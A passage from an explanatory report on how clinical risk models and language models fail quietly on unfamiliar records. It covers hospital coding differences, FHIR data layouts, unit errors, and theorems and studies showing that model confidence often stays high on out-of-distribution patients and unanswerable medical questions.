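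It isn't clear how much of the fall came from imputation. Kidney disease was much rarer in the Boston group (24% against 63%), and the study used blood urea nitrogen there instead of blood urea, a related but different measure.

### The same code with a different meaning

An input can also mislead the model even when every step handles it correctly, because two hospitals use the same code differently. In *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, Guo, Morse and colleagues (2023) compared about 84,000 admissions to children's hospitals in Toronto and at Stanford. They chose seven conditions that a blood test can establish, such as hyperkalaemia (too much potassium), so that they could check the diagnosis codes against the test results.

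Blood results were fairly similar at the two hospitals, but the use of codes differed. The odds that an admission had the relevant code were higher at Stanford for all seven conditions, from 2.2 times as high for neutropenia (a shortage of certain white blood cells) to 18.4 times for hyperkalaemia. The codes also missed most cases, with an average sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 98%. A model trained at Stanford might learn that a patient without the hyperkalaemia code is less likely to have high potassium, an inference that would be much weaker in Toronto. A format check would not detect this problem, because the code is valid and its absence is normal.

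Tests have the same problem, because doctors order them for different reasons. If a hospital measures lactate only when a doctor suspects sepsis, having a result at all is a warning sign. A model trained there may learn to treat it as one, and would then overestimate the risk at a hospital that measures lactate in everyone who comes through the emergency department. Guo and colleagues found that Toronto ran fewer of every test per day in hospital than Stanford did. The two hospitals also had different reference ranges for potassium and platelets, so the same result could count as abnormal in one and normal in the other.

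### BEDS-Bench

*BEDS-Bench* (2021) was an early attempt to measure how models trained on health records behave when patients and hospitals change. It combined two public intensive-care databases, one with adults and newborns from Boston and one with children from a hospital in Zhejiang, China. The databases used different codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests, so the researchers translated what they could and dropped the rest. They kept laboratory results only if the local code had a LOINC equivalent. The Boston database had 727 local test codes and 137 LOINC codes, while the Chinese database had 822 local codes and 118 LOINC codes.

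For six of the seven algorithms, the inputs were mostly yes-or-no entries recording whether each code appeared in the patient's first 24 hours. These models therefore depended heavily on which tests and drugs each hospital chose to order. The researchers trained each algorithm on one group of patients and tested it on held-out patients from that group and from others. The tasks were to predict death in hospital and whether the patient would stay at least three or seven more days. These are the AUROCs for predicting death, from the worst to the best algorithm:

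| Trained on | Tested on the same group | Tested on another group |
|---|---|---|
| Boston adults | 0.65–0.78 | 0.31–0.69 (Chinese children) |
| Chinese children | 0.75–0.83 | 0.43–0.50 (Boston adults) |
| Boston men | 0.72–0.82 | 0.72–0.82 (Boston women) |
| Boston patients aged 15–50 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.59–0.67 (Boston patients over 80) |

Models trained on the Chinese children ranked Boston adults no better than chance, and some models trained on Boston adults ranked the Chinese children worse than chance. Switching from men to women made almost no difference, so a new group of patients is not a problem in itself.

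We can't attribute the whole fall to the record format, because the country, the patients' ages and the treatments changed at the same time. These causes are hard to separate. A logistic regression trained on Boston adults had an AUROC of 0.94 on newborns in the same database, and one trained on Chinese children had 0.89. Sharing a database with the newborns might have helped the first model, but the second did nearly as well without it. Both figures also rest on very few deaths, since only about 0.5% of the newborns died.

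### Language models and the layout of a record

The algorithms in *BEDS-Bench* needed a fixed list of inputs. A language model can read a record as text, so it may well identify LAC_ART as a lactate result without a mapping table. But it still depends on other software to fetch the right parts of the record and lay them out.

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the main standard for exchanging health records, fixes the general structure of a record but leaves many details to each hospital. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, point out that two sites can store the same fact in different types of entry, in different fields or under different codes. A search with a small mistake can also return an empty result instead of an error. An AI agent may then conclude that the patient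 has no such record. This conclusion is plausible because "nothing found" is often the correct answer, as it was for 110 of the 424 questions in the paper's test.

Knorr and colleagues trained a small model on questions about records stored on one server, and its share of correct answers rose from 20% to 77%. The best model they tried without this training, which was far larger, reached 59%. Part of what the small model learned was how that server stores its data, so some of the gain could disappear at another hospital.

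Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, tested the effect of layout alone. The task came from medication reconciliation, in which staff compare a patient's drug lists whenever the patient moves between wards or hospitals. Five open-weight models had to list the drugs that each of 200 synthetic patients was currently taking, which ranged from one to 16. Each model saw every patient's FHIR data in four layouts:

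- raw JSON, the nested, code-like format in which FHIR data usually travels
- a table with one row per prescription
- plain English sentences, with current drugs first under their own heading
- a timeline of prescriptions from oldest to newest

That made 4,000 runs. A drug counted as correct only if its name matched the record exactly.

The errors were of two main kinds. Sometimes the software could not read the model's output as a list at all, so a user would get nothing, which is a loud failure. More often the output was a normal list with a drug missing, which is a quiet one. The study's average scores combine the two, because an unreadable output scores zero, but its counts make it possible to separate them:

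| Model | Layout | Unreadable outputs (of 200) | Average share of a patient's drugs missing from readable lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Raw JSON | 33 | 29% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Sentences | 7 | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | Raw JSON | 11 | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | Sentences | 5 | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Raw JSON | 0 | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentences | 2 | 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Raw JSON | 0 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Sentences | 3 | 0% |

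Mistral-7B improved the most. Its F1 score, which combines the share of listed drugs that are correct with the share of correct drugs that are listed, rose from 0.72 with raw JSON to 0.91 with sentences. Phi-3.5-mini's score rose from 0.64 to 0.70, but its readable lists were no more complete. The whole gain came from fewer unreadable outputs. Some outputs that were unreadable with JSON had presumably become readable lists with drugs missing.

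For Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, raw JSON had a slightly higher F1 score than sentences (0.996 against 0.985), and the study recommends it for models of that size. Yet four patients got an incomplete list that looked complete with raw JSON, while with sentences three patients got no list and the other 197 got a perfect one. The difference is not statistically significant, but a hospital worried about quiet failure might reasonably choose sentences despite their lower score.

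This model did worst with the timeline layout. It was scored as having no correct drug for 25 patients, although only two of its outputs were unreadable. Many of these errors were harmless, because the model had named the right drug but added its code number, so the answer was not an exact match.

The fifth model, BioMistral-7B, had extra training on medical papers. It produced mostly garbled text or a copy of its instructions, which made it useless for the task but would not have misled anyone. Software could not read 791 of its 800 outputs.

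Among the models that worked, missing drugs were more common than wrongly added ones in nearly every layout. Results were worst for patients taking the most drugs. On average, Mistral-7B found 96% of the drugs for patients who took one, but 24% for those who took eleven. With raw JSON, it missed hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood-pressure drug, in 34 of the 53 patients taking it. A nurse can check a wrongly added drug by looking it up in the record, but has to read the whole record to find a missing one, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

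The comparison favored the sentence layout because the software that wrote the sentences had already separated current drugs from old ones. Real records are also messier than synthetic ones. Layout probably matters less for today's best models, since all five models tested are small or old by current standards and the largest made almost no mistakes with three of the four layouts. Small models are still relevant because privacy rules lead many hospitals to run open models on their own computers.

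### The same numbers in different forms

Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, asked 17 models 1,624 questions about the vital signs of 200 real patients. Each patient's measurements appeared in three forms: a structured list of field names and values, sentences from one fixed template, and sentences in the varied styles of real clinical notes. The questions required a model to find a value, do a calculation, find the time when a value peaked or first crossed a threshold, or count abnormal readings. The table compares the structured list with the note style for three of the models:

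| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1-mini | UltraMedical-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value | 100% → 99% | 100% → 96% | 90% → 66% |
| Calculate | 97% → 94% | 97% → 93% | 67% → 43% |
| Find a time | 87% → 72% | 95% → 83% | 27% → 19% |
| Count readings | 79% → 62% | 83% → 72% | 31% → 15% |

Most models handled the fixed template about as well as the structured list, so presenting the data as prose was not the main difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues changed one feature of the template at a time. Reordering the measurements or altering the punctuation had little effect. Using abbreviations and omitting units together reduced Phi-3.5-mini's counting accuracy from 60% to 45%, probably because fewer clues connected each number to the right vital sign. The same change reduced GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by only three percentage points.

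The larger falls in the table may be partly due to mistakes in the note-style text rather than the format itself. A language model helped to build the templates for that text, and a manual check of 100 results found four with mistakes. That error rate alone could explain GPT-4.1-mini's small drop in performance at finding values. For counting, mistakes could add up over a long record, so the true effect of the format is uncertain.

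The scoring treats a missing answer and a wrong answer alike, so the study does not show how many of the errors a user would notice, though the type of question gives some indication. If a patient had six abnormal readings and the model overlooked two, it would answer "4", and a user could not tell from that number that any were missing. If the model gives a time when nobody took a reading, a simple program could check the record and reject the answer, but it would accept the time of a real but wrong reading.

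### What input checks can catch

Developers can make many of these faults loud through input validation, a set of rules that a record must pass before the model runs. The usual rules are a schema (the required fields, their data types and the allowed codes), unit checks, range checks and a limit on missing values.

| Check | Faults it makes loud | Faults it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Unknown lactate code; diagnosis code without its decimal point | Valid code that the hospital uses differently |
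| Units | Result with no unit or an unexpected one | Result with the wrong unit label |
| Range | Lactate of 54; body temperature of 98 °C | Lactate of 0.67 that should be 6 |
| Missing values | Seven of 24 inputs blank | One important input blank |

A range check can catch a fault in some patients and miss it in others. If the pipeline reads mg/dL as mmol/L, a very sick patient's lactate of 54 mg/dL becomes 54 mmol/L and fails the check. A healthy patient's lactate of 9 mg/dL (1 mmol/L) becomes 9 mmol/L. That value passes because severely ill patients have lactate levels that high, and the model gives the healthy patient a 98% risk of death.

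When a value fails the range check, some pipelines delete it and continue. The 54 then becomes a blank, the imputation step fills it with 1.8, and the screen shows 8.5%, so the range check has turned a loud failure into a quiet one. The system that Yang and colleagues built also withholds the impossible value, but it keeps the original and attaches a flag that a later program can use to stop the prediction.

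Limits on the share of missing values are hard to set. A limit of 20% would have stopped the kidney models in Boston, where 29% of the inputs were missing, but it would allow a single missing lactate among 24 inputs. A better test is how much the missing value could change the answer. In the example, the risk ranges from 4% to 99% as lactate varies from 1 to 10, so the tool should not show 8.5%. But requiring a lactate result for everyone would exclude the many patients who never needed the test. The pipeline therefore has to record why a value is missing. It can impute the value if nobody ordered the test, but it should stop if a result exists that it could not read.

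Yang and colleagues tested such checks by planting 28 faults in converted records, all of a kind that row counts and schema checks would miss. Their 55 checks caught all 28. When they removed the 21 checks that compare the converted data with the source records, reference tables and declared rules, the rest caught only 13. The same team designed the faults and the checks, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the checks would catch faults nobody anticipated. The drop to 13 is more informative because it shows how much a pipeline can miss if it inspects only its own output.

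Wrongly dated diagnoses can make a model look more accurate than it is. Hospitals often store the diagnoses from a stay without individual times, and a pipeline may date them all to admission, although doctors made some of them days later. Yang and colleagues trained a model on such records to predict death from the first six hours of a stay. Its AUROC was 0.965 on test records with the same fault, but 0.642 on records limited to what was known at six hours, while a model trained on correctly timed records reached 0.829. A schema check would miss the error because each backdated diagnosis has a valid code and a valid date.

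No check on a single record can reveal that Toronto and Stanford use a diagnosis code differently. Finding the difference requires comparing records from many patients, or someone who knows how each hospital works.

For language models, software can check the output as well as the input. In the medication study, the correct answers came from a simple filter that picked out every prescription marked "active". A hospital could run the same filter and raise a flag whenever the model's list is shorter, which would make most of those omissions loud. But the filter already produces the correct list for these prescriptions, so the hospital may not need the model for them. A language model would be most useful for finding drugs that appear only in a doctor's free-text notes, which the filter would miss.

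## Why the model's confidence does not fall on unfamiliar patients

When a record is unlike a model's training data, the model's confidence often stays about the same, and in some models it rises. Hospitals using these models therefore can't rely on withholding low-confidence outputs to limit the harm from format faults. Confidence usually depends on how far an input is from the model's decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one prediction from those that get another. An unfamiliar input can be far from that boundary, so the model can be confident in its prediction.

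### A creatinine result in the wrong unit

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood. A healthy adult has about 1.0 mg/dL, which laboratories in many countries report as 88.4 µmol/L. Suppose a model built on mg/dL estimates the risk of kidney injury during a hospital stay:

$$\text{log-odds} = -3 + \text{creatinine}$$

A healthy patient has log-odds of -2, or a 12% risk of kidney injury. If the same result arrives in µmol/L and the pipeline ignores the unit, the log-odds become 85.4 and the screen shows a risk of 100%. The model's confidence was 88% that this patient would avoid kidney injury, and it is now nearly 100% that the patient will have it. A confidence threshold can't stop this output because its confidence is already at the maximum.

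A nurse might still question a risk of 100% in someone who looks well. Suppose a second model estimates the risk of malnutrition. Here the relation runs the other way, because people who have lost muscle produce less creatinine:

$$\text{log-odds} = -1 - \text{creatinine}$$

The healthy patient's risk is again 12%, but the wrong unit lowers it to almost zero. It does the same for a malnourished patient with 0.4 mg/dL, whose risk should be 20%. The tool now clears every patient with full confidence. This error is quieter because staff expect to see a very low risk for most people on a ward. A range check would catch both errors.

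### Neural networks far from their training data

These two models fail in this way because each is a straight line that continues forever. The most widely studied kind of neural network can fail in the same way because, although it can learn curves, it is also made of straight lines.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of small units, each of which calculates a weighted sum. In a ReLU network (short for rectified linear unit), a unit passes on its sum if the sum is positive and passes on zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is a linear formula:

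$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

Here x is the list of inputs and f(x) is a list of scores, one for each possible outcome. Each row of V contains the slopes for one outcome, and a contains the constants. When a unit switches, V and a change, so the network is made up of linear pieces that meet at their edges.

A tiny network with two such units could estimate the risk of kidney injury like this:

$$\text{log-odds} = -2 + 1.5 \times \max(0,\ \text{creatinine} - 2) - 1.3 \times \max(0,\ \text{creatinine} - 5)$$

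| Creatinine | Slope of this piece | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | -2 | 12% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 97% |
| 88.4 | 0.2 | 19.2 | 99.9999995% |

This network has learned that above 5 mg/dL, more creatinine adds little to the risk. But the predicted risk still rises slightly with each increase, so a high enough creatinine value brings it close to 100%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this happens in general. Suppose we multiply all of a patient's inputs by a growing number, α. The input then moves along a straight line through the network's pieces. There are finitely many pieces, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't re-enter it. The input must therefore eventually stay in one piece. There the scores are αVx + a, so the gap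 between any two of them grows linearly with α unless their slopes are equal.

The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, does the rest. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With two outcomes, a gap of 5 between the scores gives a confidence of 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. In the limit, for some outcome k:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

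The theorem requires that no piece have two identical rows in V, because the scores for those two outcomes would rise together and neither would pull ahead. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows very unlikely in a normally trained network. The theorem also holds only for "almost any" x, which excludes the rare directions in which the leading scores stay tied. Finally, the inputs must be able to grow without limit. Image pixels usually lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to scans. It suits patient records better, since the numbers in them have no upper limit unless someone programs one.

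Recalibrating the model afterwards does not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides all the scores by a constant. Dividing by 2 would reduce the log-odds in the last row of the table to 9.6, which is still a risk of 99.993%. Having the model abstain when its confidence is low does not help either, because its confidence on these unfamiliar patients is high.

Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks behave differently. Their scores fade with distance from the training examples, so the probabilities become nearly equal far away. *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) obtained a similar guarantee for ReLU networks by adding a separate model of where the training data lie.

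### Ensembles and Bayesian variants

A popular way to measure uncertainty is to compare several predictions for the same patient. An ensemble gets them from several separately trained networks, and a Bayesian network in effect samples many versions of one network. If the predictions differ, the system reports high uncertainty.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extended the argument to these methods. Ulmer and Cinà let a single feature grow while the others stay fixed, which resembles a unit error more closely than multiplying every feature. Their theorem requires that V have no zero entries in the last piece of every network, so that the growing feature affects every score. Each network's answer then stops changing, so any measure of the disagreement between the networks does too. They proved this for four common measures: the highest class probability, the variance between the networks,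 and two based on entropy.

Under the theorem, the uncertainty can end up high or low. If all five networks in an ensemble end up at 100% for kidney injury when given the creatinine of 88.4, the ensemble shows no uncertainty. If three end up at 100% and two at 0%, the average is 60% and the disagreement is obvious. Networks trained on the same patients will probably agree on whether creatinine raises the risk, so unanimous certainty seems more likely for a feature with a clear effect. For a feature with a weak or inconsistent effect, disagreement may well reveal the fault. Ulmer and Cinà found that an "anchored" ensemble, whose training keeps its members different from one another, had fewer large regions of constant certainty on an artificial dataset.

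### Decision trees and the limits of the theorems

Many medical risk models use decision trees instead of neural networks. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a record and gives the same answer for every patient who ends up in the same group. Suppose the tree's highest test for creatinine is whether it exceeds 4 mg/dL, and 60% of the training patients above that level had kidney injury. The tree then gives a risk of 60% for a patient with a creatinine of 4.5 and for one with 88.4, because no further test separates them. Methods such as XGBoost add up the answers of many trees, but each tree's answer stops changing once creatinine passes that tree's highest threshold, so the sum eventually stops changing too.

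Unlike a ReLU network, a tree therefore does not grow ever more confident as values become more extreme, but its confidence does not fall either. It gives a patient with an absurd value the same prediction as the most extreme patients in the training data. This can make the error quieter, because a risk of 60% is easier to believe than one of 100%.

The theorems apply to inputs very far from the training data, but most unfamiliar patients, like the toddler with a heart rate of 130, are not that far away. The model's confidence for the toddler is the same as it would be for an adult with the same numbers, whether that is high or low. Ulmer and Cinà also leave out categorical inputs, such as diagnosis codes, because a category cannot grow towards infinity.

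The theorems also do not cover transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a word cannot be multiplied by 1,000 the way a numerical measurement can. Most transformers also rescale their internal values at every layer, which stops them from growing without limit. Many use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to it. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether a language model is overconfident on unfamiliar cases.

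### Intensive-care models on corrupted records and excluded patients

In *Trust Issues* (2020), Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà tested uncertainty measures on models that use data from an adult's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital. They used 21,139 stays from one Boston hospital and 38,072 from a database of many American hospitals. They calculated 588 features from 14 measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood glucose. The features included averages and extremes over different parts of the 48 hours.

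They trained a logistic regression, ordinary neural networks, three kinds of ensemble and two Bayesian variants. All but one predicted death about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85. The exception was a Bayesian method called Bayes by Backprop, which scored 0.63 on the Boston database and 0.61 on the other.

**Corrupted values.** For the first test, Ulmer and colleagues picked a feature at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test record. They repeated this with 100 different features and measured whether each model was more uncertain about the corrupted records than about the originals. For most models, the AUROC was far below 0.5 and fell further as the corruption grew, which means these models were more certain about the corrupted records. A hospital that used them and reviewed the least certain predictions would have reviewed mostly intact records.

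The anchored ensemble and Bayes by Backprop did better, though the researchers suspect Bayes by Backprop was uncertain mainly because it fitted the data badly. Two methods that measure how unusual a record is, without predicting death, also did well here.

In the second, more realistic test, the researchers removed one group of patients from the training data, trained the models on the rest, and checked whether uncertainty was higher for the missing group. It mostly was not. The table shows results for five of the groups from the Boston data. It omits Bayes by Backprop, which predicted poorly throughout.

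| Group missing from training | Features that differed significantly | Did uncertainty reveal the group? | AUROC for death in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 70% | Yes | 0.34–0.47 |
| Planned admissions | 64% | No | 0.86–0.88 |
| Emergency and urgent admissions | 59% | Barely | 0.71–0.75 |
| Acute kidney failure | 57% | No | 0.77–0.78 |
| Black patients | 51% | No | 0.83–0.85 |

Newborns were the exception, and the warning was badly needed because the models' AUROC on them was below 0.5, meaning the models tended to give higher risks to the newborns who survived than to those who died. In *BEDS-Bench*, the AUROC on newborns was 0.94. The difference may be because the models with the lower AUROC relied on vital signs, whose normal values are very different in newborns, instead of codes for tests and drugs.

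The models were especially bad at identifying planned admissions as unfamiliar, probably because patients who come in for planned surgery seldom die, so the models are highly confident that they will survive.

A missing warning matters only if the predictions are poor, and for several of these groups they were not. Models trained without Black patients ranked them about as well as they ranked everyone else. Emergency patients are the most worrying group, because the models were clearly worse for them and gave almost no warning. Part of that drop may have occurred because emergency patients made up 87% of the data, so a model trained without them had far fewer examples to learn from.

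Finally, the researchers treated each database as unfamiliar to models trained on the other. The two databases hardly overlapped when plotted together, yet most uncertainty measures failed to tell them apart. The anchored ensemble and Bayes by Backprop succeeded when trained on one database but not when trained on the other. Every model except Bayes by Backprop again predicted well, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.91. This result could reasonably satisfy someone who wants to know whether a prediction is wrong, but not someone who wants to know whether a record comes from a new hospital.

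### Does a language model's confidence fall?

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in at least three ways. They can ask the model to state a figure, such as "90% sure", read the probability it internally assigned to its answer, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) used the third method on 100 questions with an unusual twist. One question describes a patient on blood thinners who was born without a brain, and a model that follows the familiar pattern suspects bleeding in the brain. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, answered 52% correctly, while five physicians averaged 66%. The models were overconfident, often giving the same wrong answer in most of 15 attempts. Agreement between attempts is a weak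 safeguard when a model keeps making the same mistake. These models date from around the end of 2024, and newer ones might avoid many of these mistakes.

A model's confidence does fall when a case has visible gaps. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, on 45 short cases written for the study, in which a patient had signs of Alzheimer's disease, depression or both. The model's average stated confidence was 85% when the evidence was strong and clear, and 64% when the evidence was balanced and information was missing. The drop was in the right direction, but 50% would be more appropriate when the evidence is balanced between two diagnoses. In cases that moderately favoured Alzheimer's disease but contained conflicting signs, the model was right 44% of the time but stated 73% confidence, although this result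 comes from only nine trials, drawn from three cases.

Results for larger models are mixed. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) ran a test with 500 exam questions, replacing the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Stated confidence, original questions | Stated confidence, correct option removed | Chose "insufficient information" |
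|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 86% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 87% | 37% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91% | 97% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 100% | 24% |

GPT-5 chose a wrong option more often than GPT-4o did, but its confidence fell the most, so it was wrong with high confidence on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. The test is harsh, however, because "insufficient information" was not quite true. The question still contained enough information to answer it, and only the right option was missing.

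The same paper compared stated with internal confidence. When the correct option was missing, Llama-3's stated confidence averaged 97%, but the internal probability of its chosen answer averaged only 28%, close to the 25% of a blind guess among four options. The internal figure was therefore much more accurate on these questions. But it could hardly have varied between them, because its average was just above 25%, the lowest possible value for the most probable of four options. It would be a useful warning only if it were clearly higher on questions the model can answer. For GPT-4o, the two figures were close (86% stated and 88% internal), so using the internal one would have made little difference.

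### Questions about an organ that does not exist

*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaMedQA, a test of 1,373 multiple-choice questions. For 162 of them, the correct choice is "I don't know or cannot answer", and 100 of those are certain to be unfamiliar because they concern a fictional organ, the Glianorex. The paper reports that models had trouble recognising the limits of their knowledge and adjusting their confidence.

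Two studies have since repeated the test with newer models. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-5.5. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, and Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to the options it receives instead of writing text.

| Model | Correct answers | Average confidence | Unanswerable questions recognised |
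|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56% | 80% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83% | 97% | 9% |
| Jev | 75% | 81% | 10% |

The wording of the task is a more likely explanation for GPT-6 Sol's much worse performance than GPT-5.5 at recognising unanswerable questions than a real difference in ability. The study of GPT-5.5 also required the model to say whether it needed more information, which may have acted as a hint. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave no such hint, and they note that GPT-4o's score on the same questions rose from 4% to about 50% when the instructions warned that some questions might be unanswerable. Clinicians will seldom add that warning, because they don't know in advance which cases need it.

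On the 100 questions about the fictional organ, Jev chose a specific medical answer 52 times, "none of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" 10 times. "None of the above" is defensible, since none of the medical answers was true. Jev can't make up an answer outside the list, but it still chose a meaningless one from the list about half the time.

A model may be able to identify the problem even if its first answer gives no sign of it. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT recognised the organ in a Glianorex item as fictional when the researcher asked, after it had answered, whether it could be wrong. It did the same for a disease that the researcher had just invented. These are single examples, and before relying on the follow-up question, a hospital would need to know how often it makes a model abandon a correct answer.

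GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence was too high but still informative. The model gave at least 90% confidence to 180 of its 237 wrong answers on MetaMedQA, so a hospital that withheld answers below 90% would still show three-quarters of the errors. Yet right answers tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.80. If the hospital accepted only the most confident half of the answers, about 94% of those would be correct. This would require a threshold well above 90%, which the hospital could find only by testing the model on cases with known answers.

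A confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones well on one kind of case may not do so on another. Jev's AUROC for this was 0.85 on MetaMedQA but 0.65 on difficult diagnostic cases from medical journals. Its average confidence fell from 81% to 70% on the journal cases, roughly in line with its accuracy, but it fell for right and wrong answers alike. On those cases, one in four of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence was wrong. GPT-6 Sol had a higher AUROC on the same cases, 0.77.

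### Rare diseases

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing models on unfamiliar real patients. The researchers gave language models the clinical findings of 2,000 patients with genetic diseases and asked for five possible diagnoses, with a confidence for each. For diseases that affect at least one person in 100,000, most of the eight small models named the right disease first in 33% to 41% of cases. For rarer diseases, none of the eight exceeded 5%, but their stated confidence remained far too high.

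The models differed in how well their confidence separated right from wrong diagnoses. Llama-3.1-8B gave its highest confidence to 92% of the patients with the rarer diseases, so its confidence could hardly distinguish one of these patients from another. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's confidence separated right from wrong diagnoses very well, with an AUROC of 0.90, but only 16% of its most confident diagnoses were correct.

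The reason is that the model had so few correct answers to find. If a model is right for a share p of patients and the hospital accepts its most confident share c, then

$$\text{accuracy of accepted answers} \leq \min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right)$$

Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right for 4.3% of these patients, or 43 in 1,000. If a hospital accepted the model's 100 most confident answers out of 1,000, at least 57 would be wrong however its confidence was recalibrated, because only 43 answers were correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, was right for 22% when it reasoned before answering, so its top 100 could all be correct. When the answers were ranked by the model's actual confidence, at least half of the top 100 were correct.

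## Notes and messages in non-native or unusual English

A patient with a common disease can still be unfamiliar to a language model if the case is described in unusual English. The writer may be using a second language, typing in a hurry or dictating to speech-recognition software. The clinical facts are the same as in a standard note, but the model may give a different answer, normally in the same fluent English as any other.

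### How wording can mislead a model

Here is an invented note, first in standard English and then as a hurried Spanish-speaking doctor might write it. The words in bold could mislead a model.

> Man, 61. Has had a cold since Monday. Took warfarin until last month. No fever or chest pain. History of hypertension. No known drug allergies.

> Man, 61. **Constipated** since Monday. **Takes** warfarin until last month. No fever, **chest pain**. History of **hypotension**. **Now** known drug allergies.

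"Constipated" is a literal translation of the Spanish *constipado*, which means having a cold. "Takes" is in the present tense, although the man has stopped the blood thinner. In "No fever, chest pain", it is unclear whether "no" also applies to the chest pain. "Hypotension", low blood pressure, is a misspelling of "hypertension", high blood pressure. Speech-recognition software might transcribe "no known" as "now known".

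A spellchecker would catch "diabtes", but every word in the second note is a real word, and each wrong reading would be ordinary in a medical record. Some of the errors can still be corrected from the note itself. "Until last month" shows that the man has stopped taking warfarin, so a model that lists it as a current drug has misread the note. But nothing in the note shows that "hypotension" is wrong, so a doctor would probably make the same mistake.

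Unusual phrasing can mislead a model even when the grammar is correct. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one shaped by money and work troubles and the other by family and tradition. In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", where the clinical version has "no hallucinations". Given the clinical version, 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease, a frontotemporal dementia, but 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for visual hallucinations, when given the patient's version, apparently because they treated the denial as a report of hallucinations.

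Across 12 open models, average accuracy was 63.5% with the clinical voice and 54.6% and 53.1% with the two patient voices. The questions were multiple choice, so the models gave wrong answers without any warning. The patients' versions were more than twice as long and often added details, so they differed in more than wording. However, 84 of them happened to contain the whole original case word for word, and accuracy on those was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical voice. The extra material might explain that drop, since no facts were missing.

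### Altered patient messages

The best-known test of typing errors is *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), from MIT. The researchers made nine kinds of change to 147 posts from a medical forum on Reddit and to 61 AI-written summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient. To imitate people with limited English or little experience of computers, they inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions. Other changes made the message more emotional, put it in capitals or swapped the patient's gender.

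GPT-4, two Llama-3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered the messages. A program then extracted three yes-or-no recommendations from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other resource. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the researchers subtracted the changes they saw when they simply asked again. These are the remaining changes in the advice to manage at home, in percentage points:

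| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to self-care | Changed to self-care against doctors' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Average of all nine | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

(The last column covers only cases for which the researchers had a doctor's answer, so it can exceed the one before it.)

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions, but the table suggests a smaller shift towards self-care, averaging under 5 points. The figure of about 7 points includes changes in either direction. Typing errors made the advice less stable without clearly pushing it towards self-care, although they reduced recommendations to see a clinician by about 2 points.

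The instructions invited the models to ask for missing information. But Gourabathina and colleagues scored only the extracted recommendations, so we don't know how many of the changed answers came with a caveat.

In a second experiment, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, some through a simulated conversation. Typing errors lowered accuracy by about 7 points. The models had to give a diagnosis without an explanation, so their errors were quiet by design. All seven changes in this experiment, including putting the text in lower case, lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. If wording were the main cause, the drops would probably differ more, so something else about the altered copies may account for part of the drop.

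### Are clinicians more stable?

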